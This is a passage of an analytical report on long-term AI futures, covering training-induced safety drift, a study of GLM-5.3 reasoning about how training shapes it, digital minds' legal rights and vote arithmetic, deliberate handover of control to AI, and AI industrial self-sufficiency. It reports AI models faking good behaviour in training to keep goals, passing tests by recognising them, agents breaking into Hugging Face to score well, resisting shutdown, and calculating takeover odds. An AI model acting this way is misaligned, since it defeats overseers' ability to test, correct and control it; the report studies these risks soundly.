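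The models gradually became less safe. Near the worst point in training, one model's compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests had risen from 26% to 94%, and another's from 31% to 97%. The models did not get worse at mathematics or following instructions, so ordinary tests of ability would have missed the change. Even feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals raised compliance, from 31% to as much as 55%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not raise compliance, although the researchers found particular harmless prompts that did.

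Many small updates that each look harmless can add up to a large, unintended change. The problem was worse in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which suggests it may be worse still beyond that size. But each round was a small adjustment rather than a new generation, so the results don't show how fast values would drift over generations. The models also became more willing to do what users asked, which is dangerous but isn't a move towards goals of their own.

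### Models that think about their own training

Early signs suggest that models can consider how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports on tests at Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about its effect on future models, even though the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later.

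GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning and behave well during training to keep them. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards.

GLM-5.3's reasoning is more relevant to lock-in than to drift. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) defines "intent drift" as a shift away from an agent's intended goals over successive updates, and cautions that experiments on models behaving well only under training or oversight don't by themselves establish such drift. The findings on GLM-5.3 don't show that the model succeeded in protecting its values.

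## Digital minds with legal rights: citizens that can be copied

If AI systems come to have wishes about their own future, some people will want the law to respect those wishes. They may believe that any mind able to suffer deserves protection, or they may expect AI systems to behave better if they have something to lose. Legislators could then give digital minds freedom, property rights and finally the vote, each time for reasons that most voters found convincing. Humans would lose control once the new citizens outnumbered them.

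### Why digital minds could claim so much

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some widely accepted principles could be disastrous for people if they also applied to digital minds. These include equal votes, welfare payments without discrimination and the freedom to reproduce. A computer can copy an adult digital mind as soon as someone supplies the hardware, without the nine months of pregnancy and many years of growing up that a human needs.

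Digital minds might also need much less to live on. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an amount of energy that could sustain either one person for a month or ten digital minds for a year. If energy were scarce, the choice would be between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year.

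Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". Anyone who thinks resources should always go where they do the most good would have to give such beings everything, even if humanity died out. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, and few people hold such a strict view. But a health service that buys the treatments offering the most years of life for the money would face a milder version of the same choice.

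Digital minds could push people aside even if their values were familiar. An emulated human brain with an ordinary sense of fairness might vote to move public money from people to digital minds because it thought the money would do more good there.

### The arithmetic of copying

If one million digital citizens doubled in number every month, they would pass eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, in about 13 months, because thirteen doublings multiply a population by 8,192. The growth rate matters much more than the starting number, since starting with 1,000 instead of a million would delay this by only ten months.

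| Growth of the digital population | Time from one million to eight billion |
|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 13 months |
| Doubles every year | 13 years |
| 10% a year | 94 years |
| 1% a year | About 900 years |

With one vote each, digital citizens would then control taxes, welfare and the law of property. One vote per mind can't survive unlimited copying.

Hardware would slow the growth at first. On the estimates Restrepo uses, the world's computers could run between 1,000 and a million minds that each need as much computing power as a human brain. Doubling the number of minds every month would soon require either an extraordinary supply of chips or much more efficient minds. But voting takes little time, so a computer able to run one mind continuously could instead run about 700 minds for an hour a month each, and all of them might claim a vote.

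Welfare payments would become a problem even sooner. Suppose a country pays 100 million people a basic income of $20,000 a year, for a total of $2 trillion. If 900 million digital citizens joined with equal claims, the same budget would pay everyone $2,000. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but most people couldn't live on it. Distributing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would be even worse for people, because the amount that supports a person for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

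### Limits on copying and voting

Shulman and Bostrom look for limits that people would accept for themselves if they could reproduce as easily as digital minds can. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict births. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their copies.

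A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections. Digital minds would be cheap to support, so a rich party or company could afford bonds for millions of loyal voters. Permits that limited growth to 1% a year would work better, since people would have centuries to adjust. However, digital minds would help elect the politicians who set the limit, and even a small bloc can decide a close election.

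Under vote-sharing, a digital citizen that made 999 exact copies of itself would gain no voting power, because each of the 1,000 minds would cast a thousandth of a vote. But someone could alter each copy slightly and call it a new person, and copies that had lived apart for 20 years could fairly complain that they were no longer the same voter.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. They suggest giving less political power to illegally mass-produced copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them. They also accept that governments would have to monitor privately owned computers. An AI inspector might limit the invasion of privacy by reporting any crimes and then erasing its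 memory of everything else, but a future dictator would still find such a system very useful.

Another option is to create digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property. Many people would object to parents engineering a child's loyalties in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers can't avoid choosing some preferences, and that a well-designed mind need not feel conflicted about them. The plan would still depend on those preferences lasting through many generations of successors.

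If they did last, people might not need much. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources. One gives everything to people, another gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives people 0.01%. If the economy grew 100,000-fold, that 0.01% would be ten times the size of today's economy. In a later paper, they suggest that existing humanity should control a larger share, such as 10%.

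Either promise would be hard to sustain. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations were as frequent as they have been historically, but in a society running at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. For example, if an upheaval came once in every century that digital minds experienced, and their society ran 1,000 times faster than ours, a person would face 800 upheavals in an 80-year life. Even with a 99% chance of keeping their property each time, they would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of keeping it throughout.

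### Would rights make AI safer?

Another case for AI rights doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on American legislation, notes that some scholars think corporate-style legal personhood may be needed to encourage AI agents to behave safely and productively. An AI that can own property, make contracts and sue has a lawful way to pursue its goals, and less reason to hide them because it can bargain openly.

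In the earlier takeover example, an attempt made sense for an AI once its chance of success exceeded 10%. If property rights made cooperating five times as valuable to the AI, that threshold would rise to 50%.

Property may not be worth much to an AI worker, though, if competition from its own copies leaves it with nothing to save. Limits on copying could therefore help with safety as well as elections.

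Rights could also make a takeover easier. An AI that once had a 5% chance of success might use its lawful earnings to buy data centres and hire lobbyists, raising its chance to 60%, which would exceed even the higher threshold. Wherever the legal limits were set, some systems would gain from secretly breaking them. Most people obey the law partly because they care what others think of them and partly because they expect the police to be stronger than they are, but a very capable AI might have neither reason to obey.

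The argument for rights seems strongest while AI systems are too weak to seize power but capable enough to cause serious harm. Property rights granted then would still exist when the systems were stronger. Wealth might pass to them through ordinary saving and investment, as it could to AI-run companies. The courts would enforce the AI systems' claims, so people who objected could not appeal to the law as they could against a violent takeover. Taking the property back would mean confiscating it from owners who had done nothing wrong and who might by then be a majority of voters.

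Bostrom and Shulman discuss a more cautious approach, in which developers could save copies of early AI systems, including misaligned ones that people had restricted for public safety, and compensate them after the most dangerous period. This would give a system something to gain from cooperating without giving it resources to fight with in the meantime. It would work only if the system believed people would keep the promise.

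### The law in late 2026

Since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it isn't conscious or make similar provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills.

The votes have been lopsided. Tennessee's bill, which excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person", passed by 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House approved a bill on AI consciousness by 94–2. Support comes from both parties. A Republican introduced Washington's bill, and a Democrat is proposing one in Kentucky (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Ohio's House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient, has moved more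 slowly, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expects no AI regulation there in 2026.

These votes are weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than they seem. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces Washington's bill to a backlash against a local vote that gave a river legal rights. The bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. According to the article, most of the states it covers never debated AI consciousness as a separate issue. Other sponsors want to stop companies blaming their software for accidents. Ohio's sponsor gave a religious reason, that people bear God's image.

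None of the laws or bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review the science, though a later legislature could still repeal them. A court challenge to Utah's law was also pending in June 2026. The law counts courts among the government bodies it covers, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues that it violates the separation of powers.

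Some of the wording could cover much more than chatbots. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online analysis, quotes a definition that includes any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". An emulated human brain would probably count, so a person who survived only as an emulation could lose their legal status.

### Whether a company could own things for an AI

Companies are already legal persons that can own property and sign contracts, though they can't vote. If a company's only director approved every decision an AI recommended, the AI would in practice control the company's assets without having any legal rights.

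Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban* describes a Missouri bill that would bar AI from corporate roles and from owning property. But a human director could still follow an AI's advice, and it would be very hard to write a law that prevented this without also banning ordinary business software.

As long as the director can legally refuse, people can take back control. The risk is greater if the company's founding documents oblige the director to follow the AI, or if companies own one another in a chain and no person clearly has the power to change the instructions. Courts might refuse to enforce such an arrangement, but somebody would first have to notice it and have the right to sue. Laws that always hold a person or company responsible for an AI's actions would help, because they would give someone a strong reason to monitor it.

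The current laws are therefore a much better barrier to AI votes than to AI wealth.

### The disagreement between Anthropic and Suleyman

Even while AI models have no legal rights, companies disagree about how to treat them. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models, effective 12 November. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Anthropic enforces it with a feature, introduced in 2025, that lets Claude end a conversation. The ban is a condition of service, so it gives Claude no standing in court.

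Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had already attacked the thinking behind such measures in September. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document saying that Claude's moral status is uncertain, then treats Claude's uncertainty as a sign that it might matter morally. Suleyman thinks consciousness probably requires a living body. He also argues that an AI trained to believe it may have rights could be impossible to control.

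His first point is a good one. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15–20% chance of being conscious, and that figure is very weak evidence if training shaped the answer. But weak evidence for consciousness doesn't show that the true chance is zero. In *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, Landymore (2026) reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI agents if he saw evidence of consciousness.

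Suleyman and the supporters of AI property rights make opposite predictions about control. He expects a system that believes it has rights to resist people, while they expect a system without rights to have more reason to resist. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the agents that broke into Hugging Face also believing that people had wrongly imprisoned them. But those agents were trying to score well on a test, so the incident isn't evidence of whether such a belief would have made them behave worse. Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar models with different beliefs about their status and comparing how often they resist shutdown.

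### How likely broad rights are

Digital minds look very unlikely to get the vote in the next few years, at least in the United States. Lawmakers have passed bans by huge margins, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition. Supporters would have to win over many legislatures and persuade them not to limit copying, even though a limit is obviously needed because unlimited copies could outvote everyone else.

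This is much harder to predict over several decades. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25–30% chance that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within ten years. Such experience wouldn't guarantee rights, as the treatment of farm animals shows, but it would strengthen the case for them. Legislators might also vote differently if convincing digital copies of dead people were asking not to be switched off.

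AI systems seem more likely to get narrower rights first, such as protection from cruelty or permission to hold money for a specific purpose. A country that wanted to attract AI businesses might go further and let AI systems own companies outright. Only one government would need to do this, and people elsewhere could end up trading with those companies whatever rights their own laws gave AI.

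## Handover and succession: people give up control on purpose

Some people who build AI expect to deliberately give it the power to run the world, and a few look forward to it. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Teslo (2026) separates two positions that people often confused in the debate of late 2026. In a handover, people survive and let an AI they have judged to be aligned direct the future. In succession, AI replaces people, which supporters of succession consider acceptable or even good.

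If a handover worked as intended, the AI would still be serving people, like the guardian Yudkowsky once hoped to build, so the result would not be a detached civilisation. Succession would produce a detached civilisation, provided the machines could last. Supporters of handover would see human extinction as a failure of the plan, while supporters of succession might see it as the end of humanity's part in a history that the machines would continue.

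### People who welcome a successor

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is probably the best-known supporter of succession, but we know his views mostly from people who have argued with him or listened to him. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page debating the subject with Elon Musk at a party. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. He called Musk a "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Tegmark was writing from memory, and he does not say that Page hoped people would die out.

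Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made his own case in public. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said people should not resist succession but "embrace and prepare for it". He gave the reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could decide how the world should be run.
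2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people augmented by it. His first step seems too strong. Countries have agreed on narrower matters, such as banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and only a few of them can make or buy enough advanced chips to build a superintelligence. The fourth step holds between humans and chimpanzees but much less among humans, since presidents are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. Even if all four steps were right, they would show only that succession will happen. To argue that people should welcome it, Sutton compares AI systems to offspring, much as Moravec and Hanson do.

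Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, is more selective. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Faggella thinks a reckless race would probably produce something unworthy, so he favours international coordination. For the next few years, he could support the same policies as many people who want humanity to stay in charge.

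Musk's position is less clear. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped people were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. In October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports, he described this role as a possible success, though he still spoke of AI's dangers. Teslo quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and thinks he now accepts succession. But Musk doesn't say in that remark what would happen to people. He has also long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to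 AI* (2026), which implies that they would survive.

Ginevra Davis makes a more openly successionist case in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026), which begins with Musk's old tweet. She suggests that creating successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, because "man evolved to mine the silicon". But evolution has no purposes, and even if it did, people wouldn't be obliged to serve them. Teslo has overheard people say it would be fine for everyone to disappear if something better took their place, but doesn't think this view is common.

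### What a handover would involve

Handover has more supporters, but few of them say in detail how it would work. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, tries to in his essay "Against Against Handover". The essay presents several versions, and Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, which he calls "God". In this version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo regards *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete account of a handover.

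A government could hand over less power than "God" would have. It could let an AI draft its budget, or run the health service until parliament voted otherwise. It could even give an AI full control for ten years, with a referendum at the end. "God" goes further than these because the AI would choose the ends as well as the means. Alexander would let it pick a direction "for itself and for humanity", so it might have projects of its own that no human wish could change. Whether that counts as detachment depends on what "fully aligned" means. The AI could end up overruling people if it means doing whatever is good, but not if it means doing what people want.

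Supporters of handover often compare it to self-driving cars (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, if AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in charge could be irrational or even unethical.

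The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out most of what makes handover difficult. Voters disagree about what a government should try to achieve, whereas passengers choose where the car goes and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Engineers can count crashes over millions of journeys, but nobody can repeat a handover of the world enough times to measure how often it goes wrong. A society that gives up control also may not be able to take it back, as a city can by banning cars that turn out to be dangerous.

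A better argument for handover is that the alternatives may be worse. People who kept control of obedient superintelligences could use them to fight wars or set up dictatorships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says every alternative he knows of is at least as doomed as handover, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a suggestion by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, that people could stay in control by monitoring AI closely and using aligned systems to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

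How long people should wait depends on how dangerous waiting is. Let $q$ be the probability that the AI they would hand over to is really aligned, and $r$ the probability of a catastrophe during another year of human control. If a year of further testing and repair would raise $q$ to $q'$, waiting gives the better chance of a good outcome when

$$(1-r)\,q' > q.$$

Suppose a year's work would raise $q$ from 80% to 85%. If $r$ is 2%, waiting is better, because it gives an 83% chance of success. If $r$ is 10%, waiting gives only 77%, so handing over at once is better, despite a one-in-five chance that the AI is misaligned. Two people who agree about how trustworthy an AI is could therefore still disagree about whether to hand over to it.

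The calculation treats human control only as a delay. Anyone who thinks human self-government matters should wait longer than the formula implies. The yearly risk also isn't fixed, since people could lower it by building less powerful AI.

### How a handover could end in detachment

A post on *rohinmshah's shortform*, a discussion thread about AI safety, compares humanity to the founders of a nonprofit who plan to hand over to their staff and retire. If all goes well, the staff carry on the work better than the founders could, and look after them in retirement. But the staff might force the founders out early, take the organisation in a worse direction after the founders leave, or ruin it through bad decisions as its culture drifts. New staff also influence the culture long before anyone retires. Similarly, while people were deciding whether to trust AI systems, those systems would already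 be advising them and helping to run the tests.

Those tests might not be good enough. Suppose half of all candidate systems are aligned, and every aligned system passes a given test, but so does one misaligned system in ten. A system that passes then has about a 91% chance of being aligned. Passing ten independent tests would make alignment almost certain. But if misaligned systems pass because they recognise when they are being tested, they will probably pass all ten, and the chance will still be about 91%. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

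One reply is that researchers may learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and so not have to rely on its behaviour. Another is that people could hand over control gradually, starting with a city's transport system and moving on to larger responsibilities. This would expose an incompetent or careless AI, but it would be much less likely to expose one like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which behaves well because it expects to have more power later.

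People could also keep the right to take control back. That right would be of little use if the AI commanded the army, or if nobody still knew how to run a power grid. An off switch also gives power to whoever holds it, so a would-be dictator would have a strong reason to seize it. Sharing control of the switch among many countries would make it harder to seize, but also harder to use against an AI that was going wrong. Some supporters of handover might therefore prefer an irreversible transfer, which they could see as the only way to ensure that no human tyrant ever used the AI.

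An AI that was aligned on the day of the transfer might not stay aligned. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of abandoning human interests, and nobody could reverse the change, it would have about a 37% chance of still serving people after 1,000 years. If people could notice and correct nine out of ten such changes, the chance would rise to about 90%. An aligned superintelligence might be far better than people at preventing such changes, but then it would preserve its mistakes just as well, including any its makers had missed.

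Even an AI whose goals never changed could lose touch with the people it served. An AI that faithfully followed the wishes of people alive in 2040 might refuse to change course for their great-grandchildren, who might want something different. To avoid this, its goals would have to refer to whoever is alive at the time. But an AI with great influence over culture could then satisfy people by changing what they want.

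### The dispute over Anthropic

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that most of the AI industry expects AI to end up running governments and companies. He called this belief the "silent consensus" and urged his listeners to reject it. He said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

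The argument became a public row between companies on 25 November. Mills reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. A slide from several years earlier, which came out in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

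Amodei opposes letting AI govern but supports letting it do many specific tasks. His examples included driving a car and designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Most of the earlier remarks critics have quoted against him fit this distinction. In February he told The New York Times that people would want to let AI decide in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The Straits Times also quotes his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around, but Mills explains that he was talking about AI running research projects in place of professors.

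One passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" fits less well. He described an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using rules derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this as one possibility, and has said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

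Observers disagree about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace people. This objection applies to every company trying to build such machines, whatever its chief executive thinks about handover.

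Amodei's rivals have publicly taken the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused some executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond slogans and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Keeping to such a limit would be close to the one alternative that Mowshowitz thinks could work, but OpenAI and its competitors would all have to hold back their best products.

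Handing over tasks is also hard to distinguish from handing over government when the task is building AI. Amodei said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously, and that "we may want limits" on this kind of self-improvement, but he did not say where the limits should be. Anthropic reported in its filing to sell shares to the public that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Writing code is only one part of designing a model, and people still choose what to build. If they gave up that choice too, they would have handed over much of the future without any debate about government. Apollo Research has called for companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated, so that governments can see it happening.

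### How many people want this

No published survey shows how many AI researchers favour handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, and a higher share inside the companies. The estimate is an impression, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay came out. Ball told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but he works for a company that competes with Anthropic. Prominent researchers, including Jan Leike of Anthropic and Barak of OpenAI, have publicly rejected it.

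The estimates may also count people who expect a handover but don't want one. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Such a person could easily appear as a supporter in one count and an opponent in another. A useful survey would ask researchers separately what they expect, what they want, and whether they would accept an irreversible handover.

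Public support for handing control to AI depends heavily on the question asked. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-kept pets of an AI that made nearly all the decisions. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked a milder question, about giving some seats in the national parliament to an AI, and found 51% of Europeans in favour and 60% of Americans against. Many of the Europeans were perhaps expressing a low opinion of their politicians. The two results are compatible, because a parliament with some AI members can still remove them.

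Opposition to handover now comes from several political directions. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". The philosopher Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, is founding an institute to oppose the "dangerous ideologies" behind efforts to build a "Digital God" (Torres 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). Torres hopes to influence progressives newly elected to Congress.

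Grouping the movements together helps show where ideas about digital successors came from, but it can hide disagreements about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, belong to the same intellectual world but want to ban superintelligence. Torres's more useful contribution here is a distinction, from earlier work, between our species disappearing and our species disappearing without leaving successors. Someone who promises to prevent "human extinction" may mean only the second, but a voter who heard the promise would almost certainly assume it covered the first.

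### Whether an AI civilisation would have any value

Page's charge of speciesism contains a reasonable principle. If two beings have the same experiences, it seems arbitrary to care only about the one made of carbon. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, the person's experience would not fade. If he is right, silicon can support consciousness. But an AI trained to predict text is not a copy of a brain, so the argument doesn't show that such a system feels anything.

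In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how competition could remove consciousness from an advanced civilisation. Digital workers might replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that did the work more efficiently. If consciousness was not the most efficient way to do any job, it could gradually disappear. Bostrom calls the result "a Disneyland without children", a society of economic and technological wonders with nobody there to enjoy them.

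Supporters of succession could answer that consciousness may come automatically with intelligence, or that knowledge and complexity have value even if nobody experiences them. Nobody knows whether the first is true. The second is much harder to accept, because most people would see little point in a library that no conscious being could ever read.

If the machines were conscious, they might still suffer. Selection would favour minds that work hard and spread, whether or not they are happy. A civilisation of miserable workers could be worse than an empty universe. Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious rules out Bostrom's society without conscious minds, but not a conscious but miserable one.

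If the successors would be both conscious and very happy, utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, would have a reason to favour a universe full of them. Hendrycks warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to get it. Yet haste would be a mistake by utilitarian standards. If a civilisation could last a billion years, spending 1,000 years on finding out whether AI can be happy would take only a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by more than one in a million. Bostrom made a similar calculation in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and concluded that reducing the risk of losing everything is worth an extremely long delay.

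Patience would protect people for a while, but a utilitarian might still decide to replace them once the research was finished. Most people would object that they have a right to go on living, however happy their replacements would be. Many would add that they want their families, languages and cities to continue, and that nobody needs to justify such attachments by showing that these maximise anything.

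Replacing people also seems unnecessary. Space contains so many resources that machines could build nearly all of Musk's civilisation there without touching the Earth. Anyone who defends succession over a future that people and machines share has to explain why the universe would be better if machines also took the Earth's tiny share of those resources.

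## Whether machines could run industry without people

AI systems would need working hardware to stay dominant, however they came to dominate society. Chips fail, electrical transformers burn out and turbines need new parts. An AI that can't replace this equipment depends on the people who can, and those people could refuse.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for ending this dependence: an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks this is plausible within 5–10 years. In a magazine debate with her, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee said it might never happen.

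An AI wouldn't need the whole supply chain as soon as people disappeared. If it could keep the power on, it might have years to learn to make chips. If 10% of its chips failed each year and none were replaced, it would still have 35% of them after ten years and 4% after 30. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, considers relying on this a reckless gamble. Much of the knowledge needed to run a grid or make chips exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI could be confident of replacing those engineers only after testing whether it could do their jobs, and the tests would probably be hard to hide.

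### What machines can do in 2026

| Part of the supply chain | What machines already do | What people still mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Maintain equipment and build new mines |
| Electricity | Software balances supply and demand | Repair lines, turbines and transformers |
| Chip fabrication | Automated carriers move wafers between machines | Build, install and repair those machines |
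| Data centres | Software moves work away from failed computers | Replace parts and fix the cooling |
| Transport | Robots carry goods in warehouses and deliver food in several cities | Drive lorries and crew ships |
| Repair | Robots inspect remote infrastructure | Nearly all the repairs themselves |

Machines do much of the routine work of running industry, but people do most of the repairs and construction. Without those people, even a chip plant that needs no operators would stop when something broke.

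A few factories can run for long periods without staff. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has had a plant since 2001 where robots can build other robots unattended for up to 30 days. Most factories still depend on people. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the global average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66. Even in Singapore, which has the second-highest density, employees outnumber robots by about 11 to one.

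Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, which brought the number in use to 5 million, up 9% in a year. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. But most of these robots only repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on a car frame. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) covers robots that perceive their surroundings and make decisions. In February 2026 such robots could pick varied items in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but most of their assembly and object handling was still confined to the laboratory.

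Some of the unsolved tasks resemble work that a data centre needs every day. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. In the closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws. One company showed a robot unlocking one door with a key, but did not show that it could open a different door. Rivière and Denain regard this inability to cope with new objects and places as the main bottleneck.

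Long repairs also require very high reliability. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A robot that notices a mistake can often try again, but not if the mistake broke a part and there is no spare.

Humanoid robots could in principle take over jobs designed around human hands, and sales are growing quickly. Makers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts them at more than 22,000.

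They differ more on what the robots are for. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, whereas Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, research and data collection above 60%. Some of this difference may come from how uses are classified, since a robot hired to perform at a trade fair is arguably in commercial use. Only about 4,000 of the robots went into manufacturing, warehouses and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's figures.

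### The case for an industrial explosion

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that better AI would solve most of these problems. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. Crude hardware can therefore do skilled work under intelligent control. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* also attributes the robots' failures to a lack of physical intuition rather than to hardware. Binder expects any AI that can do every remote job to have the skills to control a robot.

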